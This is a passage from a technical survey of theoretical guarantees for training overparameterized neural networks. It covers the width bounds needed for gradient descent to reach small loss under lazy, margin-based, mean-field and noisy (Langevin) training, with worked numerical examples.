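- **Order n²** neurons are enough for a two-layer network with LeCun initialisation and random data, for the same reason as in Nguyen and Mondelli's theorem.
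- **Order n³·max(w, d)³** neurons are enough for a deeper network whose other hidden layers have width w. The hidden layers start with LeCun weights, but the output weights have a smaller variance of m^(−4/3) instead of 1/m, where m is the width of the last hidden layer.

The cubic bound treats L as a constant and requires w and d to grow at least as fast as a small power of n. It also multiplies n³ by an extra factor, which is a million when there are 100 inputs and the other layers have width 100.

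The cube comes from how the proof treats the hidden layers. The proof relies only on the output weights' updates to reduce the loss and treats the effect of the other updates as a disturbance. In a deep network with ordinary LeCun weights, widening the last hidden layer increases the disturbance as fast as it increases σ². The smaller output weights reduce the disturbance by a factor of m^(1/3). This factor must be at least of order n·max(w, d), so m must be at least of order (n·max(w, d))³. But for small steps the hidden layers' updates also reduce the loss, since their kernels have no negative eigenvalues. The cube is therefore probably an artifact of the proof method.

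Nguyen's theorem may not explain how training the hidden layers helps. Every layer is trained, but the guarantee would hold even if the hidden layers contributed nothing, since training the output weights on fixed features is a convex problem. Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept the output layer fixed partly because, for some choices of scale, training all layers together can become equivalent to training only the last one.

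### About √n neurons per layer

*Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* also relies on feature matrices. Its bounds for finite deep ReLU networks require one layer with roughly n neurons, while the other layers can have almost any width. Yet fitting n labels takes only about n weights, and two adjacent layers of √n neurons have n weights between them.

*Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2023) proves that this many weights is enough to keep the kernel's smallest eigenvalue well above zero, up to logarithms. The proof uses only the weights between the last two hidden layers. The gradient for one of these weights is the output of the neuron where it begins times the error signal at the neuron where it ends. An example's gradient therefore contains the product of every output in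 the first of these layers with every error signal in the second. Two layers of 100 neurons give 10,000 products. Two layers of two neurons give four, so the gradients of four examples can be linearly independent even though each layer's feature matrix has rank at most 2.

Let p and q be the widths of the last two hidden layers. The theorem requires pq to grow faster than n·log⁸ n, and q to be at least some small power of n. Under these conditions, with high probability, the smallest eigenvalue of K at initialization is at least of order pq. It is also at most of order dq, so the bounds match when p is proportional to d.

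The theorem assumes a smooth activation and independent random inputs, such as Gaussian vectors, points on a sphere or the outputs of a generative network. Each layer can be at most a constant factor wider than the one before, so no layer can be much wider than the input. The number of examples must therefore be well below d². MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, meets this condition if we ignore logarithmic factors, since 784² is about 615,000.

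The proof uses the randomness of the examples, because there are too few neurons to treat each one as an independent sample, as the proofs for wide layers do. Once the weights are fixed, the gradients of different examples are independent random vectors. Bombari and colleagues subtract the averages that all examples share, show that this barely affects the smallest eigenvalue, and then apply a general bound for matrices with independent rows.

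#### The start that training needs

This bound on the kernel holds for standard Gaussian initializations, including LeCun and Kaiming, but the training guarantee of Bombari and colleagues requires a specially chosen initialization. For training to succeed, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue must also stay positive as the weights change.

Under Song and colleagues' general condition, initializing neurons in cancelling pairs allows a large output scale to keep the eigenvalue positive, but training is then lazy. The same is true of two-layer networks.

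The next table applies the results to a ten-layer network and 10,000 random inputs in 100 dimensions. It leaves out constants, logarithms, eigenvalues and s, and sets the width of the narrow layers in Nguyen's cubic bound to 100.

| Result | Activation | Wide layers | Start for training | Width | Width in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, plain network | smooth | all | Gaussian | n⁴·2^O(L) | above 10¹⁶ |
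| Du and colleagues, residual network | smooth | all | Gaussian | n⁴L² | 10¹⁸ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | ReLU | all | Gaussian | n²⁴L¹² | 10¹⁰⁸ |
| Zou and Gu | ReLU | all | Gaussian | n⁸L¹² | 10⁴⁴ |
| Nguyen and Mondelli | smooth | first | LeCun | n²·2^O(L) | above 10⁸ |
| Nguyen and Mondelli | smooth | first | special | n | 10,000 |
| Nguyen | ReLU | last hidden | LeCun, smaller output weights | n³·max(w, d)³ | 10¹⁸ |
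| Nguyen | ReLU | last hidden | special | n | 10,000 |
| Bombari and colleagues | smooth | none | special | √n | 100 |

The logarithms matter most in the last row. For 10,000 examples, log⁸ n is about 52 million, and including it would raise the width from 100 to about 720,000. The input dimension would have to grow in proportion, since the layers can't be much wider than the input. The true requirement is probably far lower. Bombari and colleagues computed the smallest eigenvalue for three-layer sigmoid networks with Gaussian inputs, setting both hidden widths equal to d. For each of three values of n, the eigenvalue grew linearly with d², as the theorem predicts.

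## Classification with a margin: width that grows only with the logarithm of the sample

The guarantees described so far for nonlinear networks require a width, or a number of weights, that grows as a power of n, because the network has to match n arbitrary numbers. In two-class classification, each label is +1 or −1 and the output only needs the right sign. If the starting network's gradients separate the two classes with a fixed margin, a width that grows with the logarithm of n is enough.

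### Inequalities instead of equations

Suppose a network's output starts at zero and training changes its weights by a small vector Δ. To fit n numbers, the linear approximation has to satisfy n equations, ∇f(xᵢ)·Δ = yᵢ, which takes n independent gradients if the labels are arbitrary. To classify the examples, it only has to satisfy n inequalities, yᵢ∇f(xᵢ)·Δ > 0, and a single direction can satisfy any number of these. For example, a thousand copies of one input with the same label make the tangent kernel singular, but they are no harder to classify than one copy.

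The usual loss for this task is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), here averaged over the examples. It is 0.69 when the output is zero and approaches zero as y·f(x) grows, but never reaches it. The absolute value of its derivative with respect to the output is at most 1 and at most the loss itself, and the proofs below use both bounds repeatedly.

### The margin

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, study the two-layer ReLU network of Du and colleagues, again training only the first layer. For every possible starting weight vector w, choose a vector v(w) of length at most 1, the direction in which to move a neuron that starts at w. (Neurons with output weight −1 move the opposite way.) The data have margin γ > 0 if some choice of v satisfies

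yᵢ·E[v(w)·xᵢ·1(w·xᵢ > 0)] ≥ γ

for every example. E is the average over standard normal w, and the last factor is 1 if the neuron is on for xᵢ and 0 otherwise. Any input turns on half of the neurons, so γ can't exceed ½.

With two inputs, the best v(w) points in the direction of the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the inputs that turn the neuron on. This gives the following margins.

| Angle between the inputs | γ, same label | γ, opposite labels | λ₀ |
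|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 37° | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 10° | 0.50 | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| 1° | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

Unlike λ₀, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, the margin shrinks at small angles only if the labels differ.

If a plane through the origin separates the classes and every input is at least γ₀ away from it, every neuron can use the same direction v, perpendicular to the plane. The margin is then at least γ₀/2, because half of the neurons are on.

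Ji and Telgarsky also bound the margin for noisy 2-XOR, a dataset that no plane can separate. One of the first two coordinates is ±1 and the other is 0, and the label depends on which one is nonzero. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are random signs, and the whole vector is scaled to length 1. The margin γ is at least 1/(60d), where the 1/d comes from two factors of about 1/√d. One is the size of the informative coordinates after scaling, and the other is the fraction of neurons that switch on or off when an informative coordinate changes sign. The constant 60 is conservative, since working out the integral in their proof gives about 0.22/d for large d. The dataset has 2^d points, so even if the sample includes all of them, 1/γ grows at most in proportion to log n.

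Researchers can measure the margin before training by finding the direction that best separates the starting gradients. *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) reports such measurements for networks built from adjustable spline functions. On three synthetic datasets whose classes no plane can separate, these networks had a positive margin that increased with width and was larger than that of ReLU networks with the same number of weights. The margin therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data.

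### The theorem for two layers

Let ε be the target loss, and define

R = 4·(√(2·ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/γ.

Ji and Telgarsky prove that if

m ≥ 4096·R²/γ⁶

and the step size η is at most 1, the average loss over the first 2R²/(ηε) steps is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − 3δ. Since R contains 1/γ, the width is of order 1/γ⁸ times (log(n/δ) + log²(1/ε)), and the number of steps is of order 1/(γ²ε), up to logarithms.

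Starting from 10,000 examples with ε = δ = 0.01, increasing n a hundredfold raises the required width by about 14%. The n⁶ bound would rise by a factor of 10¹², even if λ₀ stayed the same. But halving the margin multiplies the width by 256, and the constants are large. Even with the largest possible margin, ½, the theorem requires about 2 billion neurons for the original 10,000 examples.

### The proof: one good reference point

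The proof follows the distance from the weights to one fixed point where the loss would be small, without inverting an n × n kernel or tracking n separate errors.

Let W₀ be the starting weights of the first layer and W_t the weights after t steps. The reference point is W̄ = W₀ + R·U, where U assigns each neuron the vector v(w)/√m, multiplied by the sign of its output weight. The distance from W₀ to W̄ is at most R, whatever the width.

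#### Moving towards the reference point

Multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the output of this network by the same number. It follows that f(xᵢ) equals ∇f(xᵢ)·W_t exactly. The logistic loss is convex in the output, so

∇loss·(W_t − W̄) ≥ loss(W_t) − ref_t,

where ref_t is the loss at W̄ of a linear model that uses the network's gradients from step t. Expanding the squared distance after one step of gradient descent gives

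‖W_{t+1} − W̄‖² ≤ ‖W_t − W̄‖² − η·loss(W_t) + 2η·ref_t.

The expansion also contains the term η²‖∇loss‖². The gradient's length is at most 1 and at most the loss, so this term is no larger than η·loss(W_t) and cancels at most half of the decrease.

Whenever the loss is more than twice ref_t, the step therefore brings the weights closer to W̄. The squared distance starts at no more than R² and can't become negative. If ref_t stays below ε/4, summing over T steps gives an average loss of at most R²/(ηT) + ε/2, which is ε when T = 2R²/(ηε).

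#### Where the eighth power comes from

The remaining task is to keep ref_t below ε/4 as neurons switch on and off. Switching changes the gradients, which affects the linear model's output at W̄ in two ways. It weakens the effect of U, which would be harmless as long as the fraction of switched neurons stayed below order γ. It also changes the contribution of W₀, which the proof can control only if that fraction is of order γ².

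The fraction of neurons that switch is roughly the distance each neuron moves, which is at most 4R/(γ√m). Requiring this to be at most γ²/16 gives m ≥ 4096·R²/γ⁶.

The bound on the distance uses Albert Novikoff's 1962 argument for the perceptron, an early linear classifier. Let q be the average size of the loss's derivative with respect to the output. In one step, each neuron moves by at most ηq/√m, while the weights as a whole advance along U by at least ¾γηq. The weights stay within √2·R of W̄, so their total advance along U is at most (1 + √2)R. The sum of ηq over all steps is therefore at most 4R/γ, which depends on ε only through a logarithm. In earlier proofs, the bound on this sum grew with the square root of the number of steps, so they required a width polynomial in 1/ε.

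The required width depends on the number of examples, n, only because the random initialization has to be suitable for all of them. The chance that it fails on a given example falls exponentially with the width, so a width proportional to log n is enough to make failure unlikely on any of the n examples.

### A slower kind of convergence

The theorems for the squared loss guarantee a linear rate, but here the number of steps is proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.00001 takes about a thousand times as many steps, compared with 2.5 times as many at a linear rate.

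The logistic loss itself causes this. Since the gradient's length is at most the loss, gradient flow gives d(loss)/dt ≥ −loss², and hence

loss(t) ≥ 1/(1/loss(0) + t).

Reducing the loss from 0.69 to 0.001 takes at least 998 units of time at any width. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, note that even linear models with this loss fail the condition used to prove linear convergence, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a constant multiple of the loss.

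A network doesn't need zero loss to classify every training example correctly. It is enough for the average loss to be below ln(2)/n, because every example then has a loss below ln 2. For 10,000 examples, this threshold is about 0.00007. Setting ε to the threshold keeps the width logarithmic in n, but the number of steps grows to order n/γ², up to logarithmic factors.

Ji and Telgarsky's theorem also bounds only the average loss over the steps. At least one step must therefore have a loss of ε or less, but it might not be the last, because a step can raise the loss of a ReLU network. To use the guarantee, a practitioner would keep the weights with the lowest training loss.

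Taheri and Thrampoulidis bound the loss at the last step, for smooth activations and a small enough step size. If the network's outputs are bounded at initialization, their result requires a width m of order log⁴(T)/γ⁴ for T steps. The most negative eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix has magnitude at most of order loss/√m, so the problem becomes closer to convex as the loss falls.

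In both results, the required width depends on the target loss or the number of steps, but only through logarithms. Neither result guarantees that the loss of a network of fixed width will converge to zero, whereas the theorem of Du and colleagues guarantees this for the squared loss.

### Random labels and small margins

Random labels remove the advantage. To bound the margin from above, Ji and Telgarsky average the gradients of all n examples, each multiplied by its label. The margin can't exceed the length of this average, since every example contributes at least γ along the separating direction. With random signs, the cross terms cancel on average, which leaves a mean squared length of 1/(2n). By Markov's inequality, γ is at most √(5/n) with probability at least 0.9. (The paper prints 1/√(20n), which seems to be a slip in applying that inequality.)

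The factor 1/γ⁸ is then at least of order n⁴, the same power of n as in Song and Yang's general bound for the squared loss. For 10,000 randomly labelled examples, the margin is at most about 0.022.

The required width is much larger in the worst case. If no two inputs are parallel, the margin is positive for any labels, but the general lower bound on it is only s/(100n³), where s is the smallest distance from one input to another input or its negative. Substituting this bound gives a width of order n²⁴/s⁸, with the same powers of n and s as in Allen-Zhu and colleagues' theorem for deep networks.

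In this kind of proof, the required width must depend somewhat on the margin. On noisy 2-XOR data with d ≥ 20, Ji and Telgarsky consider four points that differ only in their first two coordinates. If the width is at most √(d − 2)/4, then with probability at least ½ every neuron is in the same state for all four points. The gradients then separate the points no better than a plane, which cannot separate them. For this dataset, the proof therefore needs a width that grows at least like 1/√γ, which is far below 1/γ⁸. A narrower network might still learn the task by moving its weights far from their initial values.

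### Deep networks

The identity f(xᵢ) = ∇f(xᵢ)·W_t fails when several layers train. Doubling the weights of L layers multiplies the output by 2^L, so ∇f·W equals L times the output. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, replace the identity with a bound on the difference between the network and its linear approximation. Near the initial weights, this difference is at most of order R^(4/3)·L^(11/3)/m^(1/6), up to logarithms, where R again measures how far the good reference point is from the initial weights.

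The proof requires this difference to be below ⅛ for any target loss ε. An error in the output changes the logistic loss by at most about that error times the loss, so a constant error reduces each step's progress by only a fixed fraction. Earlier work added the error to the final loss, so the error had to be as small as ε. Solving for the width m gives an order of R⁸L²², or L²²/γ⁸ when the starting gradients separate the data with margin γ.

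The best step then has at most three times the lowest loss that the linear approximation can reach within the allowed distance. Chen and colleagues also allow a small fraction of the examples to lie on the wrong side. This adds a term proportional to that fraction, so a few wrong labels don't invalidate the guarantee. But if we assume only that inputs with different labels are at least φ apart, R grows to order n^(3/2)/√φ and the width to order n¹²L²/φ⁴.

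*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reduces the factor L²² in the required width to L¹⁶ by using tighter bounds on the network's departure from linearity and on how far the weights move. For ten layers, this makes the required width a million times smaller.

| Result | Network | Width for small training loss, without logarithms | Loss bounded at |
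|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU | 1/γ⁸ | average step |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | two-layer, smooth | 1/γ⁴ | last step |
| Chen and colleagues | deep ReLU | L²²/γ⁸ | best step |
| Li and colleagues | deep ReLU | L¹⁶/γ⁸ | average step |

### Width for the best test error

Li and colleagues mainly aim to bound the loss on new examples. They prove that this loss, averaged over the training steps, is of order L⁶/(nγ²) up to logarithms, with the best possible dependence on n and γ. But the theorem requires a width of order n³·d·L¹⁶/γ⁸. The paper's comparison table omits the factor n³d, which is 10¹⁴ for 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions. Li and colleagues leave open whether a polylogarithmic width is enough for their key estimate.

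For two layers, *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the test error at the rate 1/(nγ²) with a width of order 1/γ⁸, up to logarithms. Lei and colleagues improve on Ji and Telgarsky's bound of order 1/(γ²√n) by using the weights' distance from the reference point as well as the movement of each neuron, which narrows the set of networks that training could produce.

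For regression, the width requirement is still polynomial. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves optimal test rates for deep ReLU networks when the width is polynomial in n, L and d.

Li and colleagues tested their rate on noisy 2-XOR data, where 1/γ is of order d, so the predicted test error is of order d²/n. They trained two-layer networks with 128 neurons for 500 steps, varying n with d fixed at 6, and d with n fixed at 64. The test error was about 0.15·d²/n in both cases. The experiment supports the rate but doesn't test the dependence on depth or width. For d = 6 and n = 64, with ε = δ = 0.01 and a margin of 0.046 from the integral above, Ji and Telgarsky's formula requires about 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons.

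## Guarantees for weights that move far from their starting values

Most of the guarantees for nonlinear networks so far keep the weights close to their starting values, where the network behaves like a linear model. Some recent theorems let the weights move much farther, but they guarantee less. Mean-field theory gives no explicit width, a theorem on training with noise allows some loss to remain, and a theorem for general architectures guarantees only a small gradient.

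### What a lazy network can't learn

Each neuron in a two-layer ReLU network switches on or off at a plane. Training can move this plane to suit the task, which is a simple case of learning a feature. In lazy training the planes barely move, so training can only change how the network combines its random initial features.

This matters most when the labels depend on a few directions out of many. In 100 dimensions, a random weight vector has about a 1 in 20 million chance of lying within 60 degrees of a given direction. A lazy network would need roughly 20 million neurons to have one that close, while a network whose weights can move could turn a single neuron towards it.

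Chizat and colleagues tested the effect in experiments from 2018 and 2019. They generated labels with a network of three ReLU neurons and trained a larger two-layer network on them, varying the size of its starting weights. In two dimensions, training loss fell almost to zero with both small and large starting weights. The neurons lined up with the three that had generated the labels when the starting weights were small, but training was lazy and the neurons hardly moved when they were large. In 100 dimensions, the test error rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear approximation.

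They also made convolutional networks for image recognition lazier by scaling up their outputs. The networks' accuracy fell to no better than that of some classical linear methods. The experiment with three neurons was designed to favour feature learning, but the image classifiers were ordinary for the time. The lazy guarantees still hold, since they concern only the training loss, but these results suggest that the guarantees describe a kind of training that practitioners would want to avoid.

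The guarantees also extend beyond neural networks. Chizat and colleagues prove that training converges at a linear rate for any smooth model with a large enough output multiplier α, provided that the model's output starts at zero and its initial gradients on the training examples are linearly independent. In a network, a large α can replace extra width. The weights then move by order 1/α, and the outputs stay within order 1/α of the linear approximation's outputs. Training a two-layer network also becomes lazy as its width m grows if the factor in front of the sum over hidden units shrinks more slowly than 1/m, as 1/√m does.

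Changing the training method doesn't necessarily stop a network from behaving like its linear approximation. Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit*, study a regularised Newton's method, which uses second derivatives of the loss to choose each step. In the infinite-width limit, the loss falls to zero exponentially fast, even along directions that gradient descent learns slowly. But they scale the sum over neurons by a factor between 1/√m and 1/m, and they prove that the network still behaves like its linear approximation.

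### A network as a distribution of neurons

Under mean-field scaling, the output is an average over neurons,

f(x) = (1/m) Σ vₖφ(uₖ·x),

where uₖ holds the incoming weights of neuron k and vₖ is its outgoing weight. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so we can describe the network by the distribution of the pairs (u, v). At infinite width this can be a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training moves it around like a fluid.

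This description is useful because the loss is convex in the distribution. The output is linear in the distribution, since mixing two distributions half and half averages their outputs. In the example w₁w₂ with target 1, the midpoint of the minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is a saddle. But if half the neurons are at each minimum, the average of w₁w₂ is still 1, so the mixture is also a minimum.

Convexity alone doesn't guarantee success, because gradient flow can't mix distributions freely. It has to move each neuron continuously, using only the slope of the loss at that neuron's position. To see what can go wrong, let eᵢ be the error on example i and define

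h(u) = Σ eᵢφ(u·xᵢ).

Adding a small share of neurons at (u, v) changes the loss in proportion to v·h(u). If h(u) is nonzero for some u, a suitable v would lower the loss, so h is zero everywhere at a global minimum. Training can stop under a weaker condition, because the gradient vanishes if h and its slope are zero at the existing neurons' positions. At a bad stationary point, h is therefore nonzero at some u where the network has no neurons, and adding suitable ones there would lower the loss.

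### Why a convergent flow ends at a global minimum

If the starting distribution covers enough positions, the network always has some of the useful neurons. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) uses this idea to prove that if the infinite-width flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. The result covers two-layer networks with ReLU or sigmoid activations, under technical conditions. It relies on homogeneity, meaning that multiplying some of a neuron's weights by a positive number multiplies the neuron's output by a power of that number.

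Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, give a version of the proof that shows the mechanism clearly. With time scaled so that networks of different widths are comparable, each neuron follows

dv/dt = −h(u), du/dt = −v∇h(u),

and therefore

d/dt (½v²) = −v·h(u).

If v·h(u) is negative, more of this neuron would lower the loss, and its outgoing weight grows.

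Suppose the flow converged to a distribution that is not a global minimum. Then h would be nonzero somewhere. Petit and colleagues look for an "escape region", a set of positions from which neurons keep v·h(u) below some −η forever, as long as the distribution stays close to its supposed limit. The squared outgoing weight of every neuron in this region grows by at least 2η per unit of time. If the starting distribution covers the whole space, a positive share of the neurons is always in the region, so the average of v² over the network grows without bound. This can't happen in a convergent flow, so the limit must be a global minimum.

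The two-weight example shows the same thing on a small scale. If every neuron starts at (1, −1), they all converge to the saddle at the origin, where the error is −1. A neuron at (0.01, 0.01) would grow like eᵗ near that saddle, so even a tiny share of such neurons would eventually move the output away from zero.

The argument gives no useful bound on the training time or the width. If η is 0.01 and one neuron in a million is in the escape region, the proof's lower bound on the average of v² takes 50 million units of time to reach 1. A random network of 1,000 neurons would have only a 0.1% chance of having a neuron in that region.

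Both theorems also require the flow to converge, but neither proves that it does. For the logistic loss, which never reaches zero, the flow often doesn't converge. If some network of this kind classifies all the training examples correctly, the loss has no global minimum, so the flow can't converge to one.

### Other activations and attention heads

Petit and colleagues' main contribution is to find escape regions when exact homogeneity fails. With a bounded activation such as tanh or the sigmoid, the force on the incoming weights fades as they grow, so a small disturbance could push neurons out of the region. Petit and colleagues correct Chizat and Bach's proof for this case by adding an assumption on how fast such disturbances fade. With several outputs, v is a vector that may turn away from the direction that lowers the loss during training.

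The results of Petit and colleagues cover sigmoid and tanh networks, as well as GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of the ReLU that are common in large language models. For activations that look like a ReLU at large scales, one theorem assumes that the inputs have a continuous density, so it doesn't directly cover a finite training set. Another allows finite data but requires the squared length of h to have a well-behaved local maximum. Some cases also need a level of h, or of its limit at large weights, where the slope is never zero. Petit and colleagues expect this to hold for typical networks but leave it as an assumption.

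The same approach works for an attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text. The layer has several heads, which take the place of neurons, and each computes a weighted average over positions. Under similar assumptions, if the number of heads goes to infinity and the flow converges, its limit is again a global minimum. The theorem covers a single layer with a fixed text length and one trained matrix of scores per head, whereas in real transformers two factors of that matrix are trained separately.

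### What mean-field theory gives at finite width

Petit and colleagues state that if the infinite-width flow converges, then for every ε > 0 there is a width m₀ beyond which gradient flow on a finite network ends within ε of the lowest possible loss. They give no formula for m₀. Since m₀ depends on ε, the result doesn't guarantee zero loss for any particular network.

An explicit width would require a bound on how much a finite network differs from the infinite one. Tsipory and colleagues note that the standard bounds grow exponentially with training time. For instance, if the gap were eᵗ/√m for a network with m neurons, keeping it below 0.01 until t = 10 would take about 5 trillion neurons. In 2025, Margalit Glasgow, Denny Wu and Joan Bruna replaced the exponential with a polynomial, but their bound requires stability and convexity conditions near the solution that don't always hold. A 2026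 result by Glasgow and Bruna holds for all times but assumes that the infinite network's loss converges.

Full guarantees with finite widths exist mainly for special cases. For two-layer linear networks, Zhang and Peyré need only a width proportional to d + d_out. For nonlinear networks, most results assume widely separated inputs or labels from a very simple rule. Petit and colleagues mention a guarantee for wide two-layer networks that requires linearly independent inputs, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. In Chizat and Bach's experiments, however, networks with a moderate number of neurons already behaved as the infinite-width theory predicts. These networks also did far better than networks with a very large set of fixed neurons, where only the outgoing weights were trained.

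Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, avoid the infinite-width limit by changing the training method. Each stage minimises the loss plus a penalty for changing the network's outputs, using a method related to Newton's. The network can have any fixed width, and its weights can move far over many stages. But the theorem assumes that each stage has a best solution near the current weights. It also assumes, largely in place of a width requirement, that the network can follow the ideal path closely.

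### Training with noise

Tsipory and colleagues prove a guarantee with an explicit width for networks of any fixed depth, without keeping the weights near their start. They add random noise to gradient flow, together with weight decay, a force that pulls the weights towards zero:

dw = −∇loss dt − (1/β)Λw dt + √(2/β) dB.

This equation describes Langevin dynamics, where dB is Gaussian noise and a larger β means less noise. The diagonal matrix Λ holds the inverse variances of the starting weights. With this choice, if there were no loss term, noise and weight decay would balance and the weights would keep their starting distribution. The loss is half the mean squared error over the examples.

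#### Keeping the kernel well conditioned

The earlier proofs keep the tangent kernel close to its initial value by bounding how far the weights move. Noise can move the weights arbitrarily far, so this proof instead bounds how much their probability distribution changes.

In the long run, the distribution of the weights converges to one whose density is proportional to the starting density times exp(−β·loss). By a version of the second law of thermodynamics, a suitable divergence between the current distribution and this final one never increases. The final distribution isn't too different from the starting one, so neither is the distribution at any time in between.

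Tsipory and colleagues turn this into an inequality. For any nonnegative quantity φ that depends on the weights, and any a > 1,

E_t[φ] ≤ (E₀[exp(2(a − 1)β·loss)])^(1/(2a)) · (E₀[φ^(a/(a−1))])^((a−1)/a),

where E₀ is the average over the starting weights and E_t the average at time t. The right-hand side involves only the start. The first factor stays bounded only if a − 1 is at most of order 1/β, because the loss of a random network is occasionally large. If φ is 1 when some bad event happens and 0 otherwise, the inequality then says that an event with probability δ₀ at the start has a probability of at most about δ₀^(1/β) later, up to constants.

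This is a weak bound unless δ₀ is extremely small. For β = 1,000, a starting probability of one in a million becomes 0.99, while a starting probability of e^(−10,000) becomes 0.00005. An existing bound on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue could fail with a probability of order 1/m, which was far too large. Tsipory and colleagues therefore prove a sharper one. At the start, the eigenvalue is at least of order m, except with a probability of about exp(−m/(n·log n)). (This treats as a constant the smallest eigenvalue of one neuron's average Gram matrix, which is reasonable for random inputs.)

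Raising this probability to the power 1/β gives exp(−m/(βn·log n)). The kernel is therefore well conditioned at any given time, with high probability, if m exceeds βn by a logarithmic factor.

#### The loss floor and the width

With a well-conditioned kernel, the gradient lowers the expected loss at a linear rate, while the noise keeps adding to it. The two balance at a positive loss, which Tsipory and colleagues call the loss floor. Lowering the floor requires less noise, and less noise requires a wider network. For ordinary scaling of the weights, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

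| Network | Loss floor | β for a floor of ε | Width | Width for n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | n/β | n/ε | n²/ε | 10¹⁰ |
| Deeper | n²/β | n²/ε | n³/ε | 10¹⁴ |

For a fixed target loss, the widths are therefore of order n² and n³, more than the best proofs require when the weights stay near their starting values. If the output is multiplied by an extra factor of 1/√m, as in the ReLU theorem of Du and colleagues, the required width is of order n³ even for two layers. The theorem behind these widths assumes a smooth activation, which must also be bounded in the last hidden layer, and it treats the depth as a constant.

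The speed of convergence doesn't depend on β. This improves on most earlier results for Langevin dynamics, which first show that the weights reach their final distribution. The time this takes can grow exponentially with β, so the guarantees become useless when the noise is low enough for a small loss.

Some of the required width seems unavoidable with this method. A separate theorem bounds the gap between test and training loss by order √(β/n), up to a logarithmic factor. If β grew more slowly than n, the gap would vanish for large n. A small training loss on random labels would then imply a small test loss, which is impossible because nobody can predict random labels. Any guarantee for arbitrary labels therefore needs β to be at least of order n, so the proof's condition m > βn requires a width m of at least order n².

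#### Removing the noise at the end

For two-layer networks, training can still reach zero loss if the noise stops at a suitable time, when the loss is close to its floor and the kernel is probably still well conditioned. Song and colleagues' theorem requires these conditions, so ordinary gradient flow can then bring the loss to zero. The weights have to stay close to their values when the noise stops, which may be far from their starting values.

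For a parameter K > 2, the guarantee fails with probability at most 2/K plus a very small term. A width of order n² is enough if K is of order √n/d. With 10,000 examples in 10 dimensions, K is about 10, so the failure probability could be 20%, ignoring constants. This bound goes to zero for large n only if the input dimension d grows more slowly than √n. Tsipory and colleagues believe that a similar result holds for deeper networks.

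#### Does the noisy network learn features?

The theorem doesn't rule out lazy training, so Tsipory and colleagues looked for it in an experiment. They trained a two-layer tanh network on ten 64-pixel images of handwritten digits. To meet the theorem's condition up to constants, they made the network 160,000 units wide, which gave it about 12 million weights. They trained it at three noise levels, with β between 100 and 1,000, and also without noise.

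The training loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β, as the theorem predicts. With noise, the Jacobian (the matrix of the outputs' gradients) turned substantially away from its starting direction. It turned faster in a deeper network with a width of 10,000.

This shows that the gradients change, but not that the network learns useful features. Noise and weight decay alone would eventually replace all the starting weights with a new random draw, changing the Jacobian completely without using the labels. Another of their measurements also suggests a modest effect. When they trained the linear approximation with the same noise, its weights ended up in almost the same direction as the network's, with a cosine distance of about 10⁻⁶. However, at high noise levels the network reached a lower loss than the linear approximation.

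The method also fails under mean-field scaling, where feature learning is best understood. The smaller output weakens the kernel, so the proof would need β to be at least of order nm. It also needs m to be at least of order βn, and no width satisfies both conditions. Tsipory and colleagues suggest that this is because their proof relies on preserving good properties of the random start, while mean-field training probably has to create new features that depend on the labels.

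### Stationary points in general architectures

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers ordinary gradient descent on a much broader range of networks, including transformers with many layers. Only one feedforward block near the output has to be wide. If there are n training examples, and inputs and outputs both have dimension d, more than nd hidden neurons in that block are enough. For 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, this means more than a million neurons.

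The theorem guarantees that gradient descent reaches a region where the gradient is no larger than a chosen ε. It holds for almost every starting point, so it holds with probability one when the starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian. The step size must also avoid finitely many values, and the layers may need a tiny rescaling before training.

#### Why the kernel stays positive

The proof uses analytic activations, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. These include tanh, GELU and SiLU but not ReLU. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of volume zero. The determinant of the tangent kernel is analytic, so finding one case where it is nonzero shows that it is nonzero outside a set of volume zero. The wide block provides such a case because its weights can adjust all nd output numbers independently.

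The kernel is therefore invertible at almost every setting of the weights. For almost every step size, a step of gradient descent never maps a set of positive volume into one of volume zero. For each k, the starting points that reach a setting where the kernel is singular after k steps then have volume zero. The union of these sets over all k also has volume zero, so gradient descent from a random start almost surely never reaches such a setting.

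The width of nd is probably more than necessary, because the block has about 2nd² weights (200 million in the example) to fit only a million numbers.

#### Why the loss may stay high

At step s, the loss shrinks at least by the factor

1 − η(1 − ηM/2)·2μₛ/n,

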